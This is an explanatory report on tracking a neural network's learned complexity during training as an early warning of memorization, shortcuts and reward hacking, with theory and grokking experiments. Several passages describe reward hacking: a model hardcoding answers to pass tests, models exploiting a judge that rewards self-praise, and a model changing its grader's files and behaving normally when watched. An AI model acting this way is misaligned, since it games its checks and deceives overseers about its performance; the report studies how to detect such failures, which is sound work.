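# Measuring the complexity of what a neural network learns, as an early warning of training failures

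## What is monitored and what counts as an early warning

Researchers have proposed measuring the complexity of a neural network's internal computation at intervals during training and treating a marked change as a warning. They hope to detect when a network has begun to memorize its training examples, rely on coincidental patterns, or exploit flaws in how it is scored, before the problem shows in its outputs.

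A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Activations are the numbers the units produce as an input passes through the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which the network works through examples and, when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training lowers it over many thousands of small steps. Engineers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, to inspect an earlier state or return to it. They also keep some examples out of training. Performance on these held-out data shows how well the network performs on inputs it has not seen before.

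Developers of language models add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. "Training score" loosely means whichever figure training improves, either the loss or the reward.

### Three failures behind a good score

Memorization means fitting individual training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The standard demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which replaced the true labels of ordinary images with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". This left no rule connecting images to labels, yet the networks reached zero training error and took only slightly longer than with the true labels. They did no better than chance on test images, a failure that could not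 be detected from the training error alone.

Held-out data expose that failure at once, but they do not expose a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Engineers usually make held-out data by splitting one collection at random, so the same tokens appear in both parts and the shortcut works equally well on each. They can tell whether a network has learned the task or the shortcut only by testing it on data from a different source,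 where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

Reward hacking is earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems whose prompts included a few example tests. One problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. A model answered with a function that returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other size. The reward gave half a point for code that compiles and three points for passing either the full set of tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. A real solution and a list of copied answers could therefore both earn 3.5 points, so the reward alone could not distinguish them.

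The reward used in training is the proxy reward, and a better score that stands for the intended task is the gold reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the relation into a formula for tasks where a second language model acts as judge:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues define hacking as a period when the average bias term rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. The sum of the two can keep rising throughout. Nobody can observe true quality directly in ordinary training on open-ended tasks, so they added a known bias to the judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked a clean score separately.

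### Capacity and learned complexity

Learned complexity is how much information, how many directions, or how intricate a combination of inputs a trained network uses. It differs from capacity, which is what the network could store or compute.

Researchers can estimate a network's capacity by training it on random data, which it can only memorize, and finding the point where it stores no more. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of the GPT family. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own models, measured with random labels. A capacity figure therefore means little without details of the set-up that produced it. Because the training procedure also matters, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) defines effective capacity as the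 set of solutions that a model and its training procedure can reach on some dataset.

Capacity can't serve as an early warning, because the design of the run fixes it before training starts. In the random-label experiment, the network, its size and its optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) were the same with true labels and with random ones, but the results on new images were entirely different. An internal quantity can distinguish the two cases only if it describes what the network learned.

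Several families of measure attempt this.

- Compressed size is the length of the shortest description of the weights that still preserves the network's performance.
- Measures of loss geometry, chiefly the local learning coefficient (LLC), gauge how fast the volume of nearby low-loss settings of the weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls.
- Effective rank and intrinsic dimension count, roughly, the independent directions that a weight matrix or a set of activations uses and the coordinates needed to describe a cloud of internal representations.
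- Interaction order is the number of input variables that must be present together to produce one effect on the output.
- Measures of depth or length count how many layers, or how many steps of written reasoning, a network needs to reach its answer.

These are different quantities and they need not move together. A report that "complexity rose" is close to meaningless until it names the measure.

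### Five requirements for an early warning

In a hypothetical run, a team trains a model by reinforcement learning on programming problems and computes one complexity measure at every checkpoint. Before starting, the team writes down that hacking begins at the first step where half of the sampled answers cheat, and that the alarm goes off when the measure leaves a stated range. The alarm goes off at step 4,000 and hacking begins at step 5,000, so the lead time is 1,000 steps. During that time, the team can read the model's answers, repair the tests or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

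An early warning needs a failure with a defined onset, an alarm rule fixed in advance, a positive lead time, a known false alarm rate on healthy runs, and an advantage over checks that take less compute. The hypothetical team's result would be useful, but it isn't a full early warning because it meets only the first three requirements.

A lead time measured in a single run against a single threshold is weak evidence, because the onset depends on the threshold and varies between runs. The rule about half of the answers comes from Deng and colleagues, and other thresholds are just as defensible. Wang and colleagues applied twelve pairs of thresholds, all chosen beforehand, to each of their runs and took the most frequent result. In one run, where the planted bias favoured a particular answer format, the twelve candidates ranged from step 301 to step 443. An alarm at step 350 would have come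 49 steps after the earliest candidate and 93 steps before the latest. Onset also differs between repeated runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others, the estimate was off by about 24 per cent on average.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a score computed by probing a model directly during training. Averaged over runs, the score crosses 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking, with a threshold of a quarter of answers, begins near step 164. The paper calls the 0.35 value descriptive and reports that the order of events holds for nearby values, so the order looks solid. A team in the middle of a run may not get the same 40-step warning, because it has one noisy curve instead of an average and no later data to show where to set the alarm threshold.

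Researchers outside machine learning have studied false alarms most closely. Ecologists have long looked for signs that a lake, a reef or an animal population is about to collapse. One common sign is that a system near its tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and last longer. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested this on ten honey bee colonies. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. The expected trends appeared in both the collapsing and the surviving colonies. They scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variance of the hive's temperature scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes.

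Mean temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten hives are too few to conclude much from the difference. With daily data, even an alarm based on the mean went off in three of the five hives that later failed and in all five healthy ones.

Changing the threshold does not remove this difficulty. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) treats every warning signal as a trade-off between missed events and false alarms, and recommends plotting the whole trade-off before relying on any one setting. Neural networks add a complication because healthy networks also change as they learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that the LLC shifts when language models acquire new internal structure. Some of that structure supports useful skills, so an alarm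 set off by its formation would detect a real change but falsely warn of failure.

The bee study also shows why the standard should include a comparison with simpler checks, since a thermometer reading outperformed the more theoretical indicators. For a network, the simpler checks are held-out data, test data from another source, and a person or a program reading a sample of answers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* does address whether its score adds information. The score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the score might only reflect how much the model already cheats. Among checkpoints with little current hacking, however, a higher score still went with an earlier onset. Deng and colleagues provide another baseline, a simulator that uses no internal measurements. It learns from the recorded behaviour of ten runs of a smaller model, and it predicted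 the median onset in new training recipes to within about 11 per cent before runs with those recipes began. An internal measure that takes more resources than this simulator should add something, for instance by identifying which individual run is about to go wrong.

### Retrospective and prospective evidence

Most published evidence, unlike the invented run, is retrospective. Researchers finish training, locate a known transition, compute a measure on the saved checkpoints and find that its curve bends before the network's behaviour changes. Prospective evidence requires a rule that is fixed beforehand and triggers a warning before anyone has observed the event.

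Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, is the typical case. A progress measure, a quantity that changes gradually while behaviour stays flat before a sudden jump, can show the general solution forming during the flat stretch. But as Barez and colleagues explain, researchers typically derive such a measure by analysing the finished network, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have known what to measure during the run. According to the survey, nearly all demonstrations that internal change precedes behavioural change are retrospective, and the same holds for the LLC.

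A curve matched to a failure afterwards can meet the requirement of a defined onset. It can also show that the measure changed before behaviour did in the runs examined, which matters because a measure that always trails behaviour is useless as a warning. But it doesn't test an alarm rule, because whoever sets the threshold already knows when the failure happened and can try many measures, layers and ways of smoothing the curve until one bends early enough. It doesn't establish the false alarm rate either, for a reason explained in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). A study that selects only systems known to have collapsed can measure how often the signal precedes a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows the signal, and selecting cases this way inflates the number of false positives. Repeated experiments avoid this bias if they include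 the runs where nothing happens, and training runs are far easier to repeat than the collapse of a lake ecosystem. Two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues trained never produced hacking, and runs like these are needed to count false alarms.

One reason to insist on prospective evidence is practical. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research describes finished models in great detail but rarely predicts what training will produce, even though developers can still act on a problem caught midway. For example, developers could change the data before a network has firmly memorized sensitive text. In the procedure Barez and colleagues propose, developers set an acceptable range for a quantity and decide in advance how to respond to a breach. They then monitor the quantity at checkpoints, intervene if it leaves the range, and test the model again. Existing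 studies have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system runs the whole procedure at scale.

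## Theory: why complexity should change when a network changes strategy

To set an acceptable range for a measure in advance, developers need a reason to expect the measure to change and some idea of the direction. Three bodies of theory offer such reasons. Information theory treats learning as compression, singular learning theory relates it to the shape of the loss, and researchers who study tipping points look for instability before a sudden change. None of these began as a theory of how neural networks train, so developers need to check each time whether the mathematics applies to a real training run.

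### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips has to contain those results because they follow no pattern. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to trained networks. A network that implements a simple rule should have low complexity however many parameters it has, while a network that has memorized random labels must have high complexity.

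The minimum description length principle turns this into a way of choosing between models. A model M of some data D has a cost in two parts:

total description length = H(D | M) + C(M)

C(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. H(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. The best model has the smallest total, and making a model one bit longer reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more than one bit.

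A lookup table never shortens the total description, C(M) + H(D | M). In multiplication modulo 97, for example, the answer is the remainder after dividing a product by 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, so a training set with half of them contains about 4,700 answers. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes 6.6 bits to write down, which makes about 31,000 bits in all. A network that stores the answers as a table reduces H(D | M) to zero but increases C(M) by the same 31,000 bits, and the table is useless for the other half of the questions. A program that does the multiplication fits in a few hundred bits and answers all 9,409 questions.

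Complexity also appears in bounds on how well a model will do on new data. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for a model h trained on n examples:

test error ≤ training error + √[ (K(h) + 2 log K(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2n ]

K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, and the bound still holds if K(h) is replaced by the length of any longer description of the model. With n = 4,700 and δ = 0.05, a 300-bit program has a test error at most 0.18 above its training error. For the 31,000-bit table, the bound allows a gap of 1.8, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

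High complexity removes the bound's guarantee but does not show that the model will do badly. When complexity is low, the guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. The pneumonia network that recognized hospitals could therefore satisfy the bound, so low complexity does not protect against shortcuts.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers compress the weights and treat the file size as an upper bound. Compressing the trained weights directly gives a poor bound because they contain noise from their random starting values and from the random choice of examples at each step, and noise does not compress. DeMoss and colleagues instead look for the simplest set of weights whose loss stays within a small tolerance of the original, and compress that. They have tried the method on small networks that grok.

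Training lowers the loss, not the description length, so something else has to push a network from a table towards a rule. The usual candidate is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a link between small weights and short programs. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes some function. As K grows, the smallest weights with which a network can compute the function satisfy

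smallest sum of squared weights ≈ K / log₂ K

when the unit is the square of the smallest step between two permitted weight values. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need a sum of about 50,000.

The theorem applies to networks that run the same layers in a loop and store their weights at a fixed precision. It also concerns the smallest possible weights, which training may never reach. Small weights imply a short program, but large weights may only mean that weight decay has not yet fully shrunk them. Fixed precision matters because, as DeMoss and colleagues point out, a weight can hold more information either by covering a wider range or by using finer steps, and weight decay limits only the range. In their experiments, networks trained with weight decay still stored detail in the fine digits. The size of the weights alone is therefore a poor substitute for a compression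 measure.

Description length rises while a network memorizes, because storing the labels makes the description longer. At best, then, the measure rises at the same time as memorization, not before it. That would still be an improvement on the training score, but hardly on the score on held-out data.

### The shape of the loss

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same outputs. Neural networks are models of this kind. The theory's complexity measure is the LLC. To define it, take a network at a low point of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero,

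V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC

where c is a constant. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the general form, which has an extra logarithmic factor that drops out in the simplest cases.

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the settings with loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their volume is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴. The weight can be set less precisely when the loss is flatter, so it takes fewer bits to specify, which is why the LLC counts as a measure of complexity. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC, and each direction in which the loss grows as a square adds 1/2, so 20 such directions would give an LLC of 10.

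Curvature, the second derivative of the loss, takes less computation to measure but loses some of this information. For example, it is zero both at the minimum of w⁴ and for a weight that has no effect on the loss. Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature statistics did not reveal the boundaries between learning stages that the LLC showed in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models.

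The LLC enters the theory of learning through a quantity called the free energy. In Bayesian inference, one keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

free energy = n × loss + LLC × log n

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 10, while solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.25 and an LLC of 50. Using natural logarithms, their free energies are as follows.

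| Examples (n) | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 595 |
| 7,090 | 2,216 | 2,216 |
| 20,000 | 6,099 | 5,495 |

A is favoured when there is little data, because B's larger complexity penalty outweighs its better accuracy. The accuracy advantage grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so B is favoured from about n = 7,090. The odds shift abruptly, from about 80 to 1 against B to about 80 to 1 in its favour within about 200 examples, if we ignore the smaller terms of the full formula.

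An alarm based on the LLC would give little warning of this switch, because the LLC jumps from 10 to 50 without drifting beforehand. B is also the better solution, so in this example a sharp rise in complexity accompanies ordinary, successful learning.

The free-energy argument applies to Bayesian inference. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, follows a single path through the weight settings and doesn't assign probabilities to them. It may also pass over the same data many times, so n stays fixed as training continues. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as an analogy and write that the general relation is not yet understood. They cite some evidence for it from small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that both Bayesian inference and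 gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data in these networks, and that the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the switches.

The analogy does not explain the delay in grokking. Suppose a memorized solution and a general one fit the training data equally well, and the general one has the lower LLC. The loss terms cancel, so the general solution should be preferred at every n. In practice, the network memorizes first and may keep the memorized solution for a long time. The delay must come from how gradient descent moves through the weight settings, which the free energy has no term for.

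Another difficulty is the noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the weights jitter. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) shows that near a flat point of the loss, the weights generally do not settle into a stable distribution. In steep directions they stay within limits, but in nearly flat directions they kept spreading for as long as they were observed. Researchers sometimes treat the jitter as a form of Bayesian sampling, which assumes that the weights eventually settle. The mismatch affects the part of the theory that matters most here, because the nearly flat directions are the ones that make the LLC differ from a simple count of parameters.

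Measuring the LLC during training also departs from the theory, because the LLC is defined only at local minima of the loss and a network in the middle of training is not at one. Researchers estimate it anyway by randomly sampling weights near the checkpoint and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the checkpoint's. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when they kept the samples close enough to the checkpoint. This supports using the LLC to compare checkpoints, though its absolute value in mid-training is harder to interpret.

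### Critical slowing down

Description length and the LLC both describe a network's current solution, while critical slowing down, the theory behind the failed warnings in the honey bee study, concerns the period before a change. The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, by one of the researchers who adapted the theory to neural networks, explains the mechanism using the example of a system resting at the bottom of a valley.

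After a small push away from the bottom of the valley, the system returns at a rate k set by the valley's steepness. After a time t, a fraction e^(−kt) of the displacement remains. With k = 1, 37 per cent remains after one unit of time. If the valley flattens until k = 0.1, 90 per cent remains. Under constant random pushes, the variance of the system's position is proportional to 1/k, so the same flattening increases it tenfold. Each position also resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). An observer can measure both effects without knowing what is about to happen.

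The warning depends on the valley flattening before the change, and many transitions happen without this. Physicists distinguish second-order transitions, in which the valley flattens gradually, from first-order transitions, in which the system jumps to a different valley that has become lower. In a first-order transition, the old valley can stay steep until the jump, leaving no slowing to detect. There is also no slowing to detect when one large random push throws a system out of a stable valley. Epileptic seizures are a contested case because researchers have not consistently found slowing in recordings of brain activity before seizures.

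The switch from solution A to solution B is first-order by this definition, because the slope of the lowest available free energy changes abruptly at n = 7,090. Solution A's valley does not need to flatten beforehand. If networks do change strategy in the way singular learning theory suggests, critical slowing down therefore gives no reason to expect a warning, even though both theories involve free energy and phase transitions.

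Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, derived a warning signal for training from this theory. They record the network's loss at intervals on each example in a fixed probe set. They then compute how strongly the losses on every pair of examples vary together over a sliding window of recent steps. They call the resulting covariance matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix. Each eigenvalue of the matrix is the strength of one pattern of joint variation across the probe set. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns are active. In its standard form, it is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares.

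If four probe examples give eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1, their losses vary independently, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If the eigenvalues change to 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total variation is the same but nearly all of it follows one pattern. The spectral heat capacity rises to 2.43 and the participation ratio falls to about 1.2. The reasoning is that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the skill works well enough to lower them. The method takes little compute because it needs only the network's losses on the probe set. However, it measures how much those losses move together, not complexity in the sense of the LLC or compressed size.

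Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions. They tested it in four settings:

- deep linear networks, a simplified type that researchers can analyse mathematically;
- grokking;
- the formation of induction heads, components with which a language model continues a pattern it has seen earlier in the text;
- emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely.

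According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, the signal worked in basically all of these settings without tuning. Nearly all the tests used transitions that were already known, so the evidence is retrospective and provides no false alarm rate. Emergent misalignment is the only training failure among the settings. In the others the network learned something useful, so the same spike can precede an improvement or a problem.

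The post also describes a case that the theorem does not cover. In deep linear networks the transition is first-order, yet the spectral heat capacity rose before the loss fell. The post's explanation is that the network had already turned towards a new direction but had not moved far along it. The signal therefore detected a change that had already begun, which could still be useful if the visible effects come much later.

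Some false alarms come from how the measures are calculated. If every fluctuation in the losses doubles in size, the covariances grow fourfold and the spectral heat capacity sixteenfold, even though the losses are no more coordinated. A higher learning rate (the size of each training step) could cause this. A period in which all the losses fall steadily together also produces one dominant eigenvalue, unless the analyst removes the trend first. If weights keep spreading in nearly flat directions, as *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* reports, their variance can grow simply because training continues.

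The choice of probe set creates the opposite risk, because a change that affects only examples outside the set doesn't alter the matrix. The post acknowledges that this problem gets worse with scale, since a small random sample no longer covers most of what a large model does. To detect reward hacking, developers would need to include the kind of problem the model will cheat on before they know that it cheats.

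### What to expect from each failure

Memorizing noise should raise complexity, and description length can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 training images carry a wrong label, with ten possible labels. Beyond the general rule, a network that fits them all has to store which images are exceptions, which takes about 7,000 bits, and which wrong label each one has, which takes about 3,000 more. This increase is easy to see if the rule is short, but it could be smaller than the measurement error for a network that already uses millions of bits. The spectral heat capacity may also not detect it, because storing unrelated exceptions need not make the losses on different examples vary together.

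A network that relies on a shortcut should be less complex than the task requires. Recognizing a metal token on a scan, for example, takes less complexity than recognizing diseased lungs. In the free-energy example, the shortcut is solution A and the real task is solution B. If the shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer in training, B will have the lower free energy once there is enough data. If the shortcut is always right in training, the two solutions have the same loss and A has the lower free energy at every n. Complexity then never rises, so an alarm has no transition to detect. Developers could notice the missing rise only if they knew how complex a correct solution is, and they rarely do. Low complexity is also normal early in training, because healthy networks tend to begin with simple patterns.

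Reward hacking can raise or lower complexity, depending on whether exploiting the loophole is harder or easier than doing the task. If a judge rewards self-praise, praising itself is simpler for a model than writing a better answer. Copying the example tests from the prompt, as the model in *SimHack* did, is simpler than working out how to count grid colourings. But a model needs several additional skills to find out how its grader works, change the grader's files and behave normally whenever someone is watching.

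The result can also depend on what researchers measure. A model starts reinforcement learning with many abilities, and it may keep all of them while it adds a crude trick. Its weights could then become slightly more complex while its answers, and the activations behind them, become simpler. Researchers also have to adapt the definition of the LLC before using it in reinforcement learning, because strictly it covers only losses derived from the probability a model assigns to its data, and a reward is not such a loss.

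A single threshold therefore cannot detect all three failures. An alarm for high complexity would miss the shortcut and the easy loophole, and an alarm for low complexity would go off at the start of healthy runs. Setting both an upper and a lower limit could in principle catch more failures, but the limits would have to come from healthy runs on the same task, at the same stage of training and with the same measure.

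## Small-network experiments: complexity before and after delayed generalization

If complexity rises when a network memorizes and falls when it finds a rule, this is easiest to see in a network that memorizes first and finds the rule much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles. Held-out accuracy rose sharply long after the networks had learned every training question, with no change to the data or the training procedure.

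### Modular addition as a test bed

Most of these experiments use modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed prime. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the prime 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon fitted all of the training questions, but test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

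The task is convenient because researchers know the correct rule and can test a network on every question it did not train on. The long delay also separates memorization from generalization, which usually happen together. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, call the task the "fruit fly" experiment of the field.

Researchers chose grokking, or delayed generalization, as a test case for convenience. Nanda and colleagues found the delay only when they limited the training data and used some form of regularization (pressure towards simpler weights, such as weight decay). When they supplied enough data, training and test loss fell together. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is not a practical concern for training large models, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed.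 They still think it is useful as an extreme case for testing general theories. A complexity measure that can't distinguish memorization from generalization in small networks is unlikely to do so in a language model, but success in small networks may not carry over.

### Progress measures built from the finished algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Later layers combine the angles of a and b using the standard trigonometric identities. The score for each candidate answer c is then approximately a sum, over a few frequencies, of terms of the form

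cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost one full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

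To check this account, they deleted frequencies from the network's outputs. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five key frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent.

They then applied the same deletions to checkpoints from earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the general algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed from the outputs. It stays low while the network relies on memorized answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the algorithm. The two measures divide training into three phases.

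| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one computation. In this run, a circuit for modular addition formed over about 8,000 steps while the training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been interfering.

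This is strong evidence that internal change can come well before a change in behaviour, but it is retrospective because Nanda and colleagues read the five frequencies off the finished network. They also write that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) introduces a diagnostic for modular addition that does not require knowing the Fourier circuit (the sine-and-cosine algorithm) in advance. Developers need a measure that doesn't depend on the task when nobody knows the task's solution.

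### Compressing the weights

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) introduced an early candidate measure of complexity, the linear mapping number, which is roughly the number of separate linear functions needed to imitate a network. Between memorization and generalization, it fell steadily and had a nearly linear relationship with the test loss. On one of the paper's three tasks, it also rose for a while after the network had generalized, apparently because the network was switching between two correct solutions.

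DeMoss and colleagues measured complexity more directly, as the size of a compressed file. At each checkpoint, their method works as follows.

1. Split each weight matrix into independent directions, ordered by strength, and drop the weakest. A matrix of 128 by 512 holds 65,536 numbers. If ten directions are enough, two thin matrices with 6,400 numbers between them can replace it.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a chosen step size.
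3. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it if its loss differs from the original network's by more than a fixed tolerance.
4. Compress the accepted weights with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the file size.
5. Repeat with other choices of cut-off and step size, and keep the smallest file.

The size of the smallest file is only an upper bound on complexity. The true complexity may be much lower, because bzip2 does not detect patterns such as a table of weights following a cosine formula.

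DeMoss and colleagues applied the method to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In the regularized networks, the file grew during memorization, peaked at about the point when the network had fitted the training data, and shrank as the network generalized. Without regularization, the file grew in the same way but tended to stay large, and the networks never generalized. The rise and fall appeared at every tolerance they tried.

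The result depends on careful compression. The full method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive methods. Running bzip2 on the raw weights gave an almost flat curve throughout training, because noise hid the change. A simpler version that rounds the weights without dropping any directions produced files about twice as large as the full method's, and it missed the rise and fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat complexity curve may therefore mean only that the measurement was too crude. Tighter compression takes more computation, because step 3 runs the network again for every combination of settings.

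The training recipe accounts for some of the fall in complexity. The main curves come from networks trained with a penalty on effective rank and with random noise added to the weights, which keeps the weights from storing fine detail. Both make the weights more compressible. The files also remained too large for the error bound that motivates the method. With about 2,550 training examples, the bound gives a guarantee only for files smaller than about 640 bytes, and none of the networks came close. The bound therefore does not explain the link between small files and generalization observed in these experiments.

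Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different estimate of complexity and a much larger network, a transformer with 48 layers. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal-sized groups by value and cut the resulting grid into four-by-four blocks. They then scored each block by how rarely very small random programs produce it, so more regular weights score lower. The groups depend only on the order of the weights, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change the score. The total stayed high during memorization, dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalize, and was lowest at step 100,000. By then the network also relied on fewer layers and could skip layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy.

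### Compression that comes after generalization

These curves suggest that simplification and generalization happen together. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) tested how closely the two coincide for effective rank, one of the most common complexity measures. Truong trained small networks on modular arithmetic for up to 200,000 steps, far beyond the point where they generalized, and tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a list of activations. A matrix with four equally strong directions has an effective rank of 4, and if one direction dominates, the effective rank approaches 1.

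Truong defined the point of generalization as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90 per cent. At that step, effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that generalized fastest, it was about 50 and later fell to about 7. The rank took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to come close to its final value, roughly as long as the network had taken to generalize. The delay depends on how "close" is defined, but it exceeded 10,000 steps under every definition he tried.

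Measuring the effective rank too early can also hide a difference in complexity between networks. Truong held the overall size of the weights fixed in each run and compared several levels. Networks at two neighbouring levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48 when they generalized, but after long training the first ended at about 42 and the second at about 12.

The network whose effective rank stayed at 42 reached a test accuracy of about 99 per cent, but never 100. Truong treats it as a boundary case and leaves it out of his timing statistics. It learned almost all of the task while keeping an effective rank that looks like memorization, so a high rank is not enough for monitoring to identify a network that has failed to generalize.

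The overstatement was smaller in a transformer, at 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, but the delay was again long, with a median of about 27,000 steps. The delay also depends on the network's design. When Truong changed a transformer only by adding layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard average and spread, the share of the total fall in rank completed by generalization dropped from 0.87 to 0.25. If the rank started at 50 and ended at 10, it would be about 15 at generalization without layer normalization and 40 with it. This experiment used few random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random starting weights), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Truong suspected that normalization delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and he tested this against criteria fixed beforehand. He rejected the explanation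 because a network with only that property compressed early, completing 0.90 of the fall in rank by generalization.

Because normalization is standard in language models, the result complicates using effective rank as a live signal. A threshold set on one design could be wrong for another. The rank may also change long after it appears to have settled. In some of Truong's runs with weak weight decay, it settled at about 22 after generalization, then dropped to about 4 much later, as the overall size of the weights doubled.

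Truong criticizes measuring complexity only once, at the transition, and also disputes a 2024 claim by Yunis and colleagues that networks find low-rank weights at the same time as they generalize. His criticism does not apply to DeMoss and colleagues, who tracked complexity throughout training. Compressed size and effective rank also measure different things. Compressed size covers every weight in the network and depends on how precisely each must be stored, while Truong's main figures are counts of directions in one matrix.

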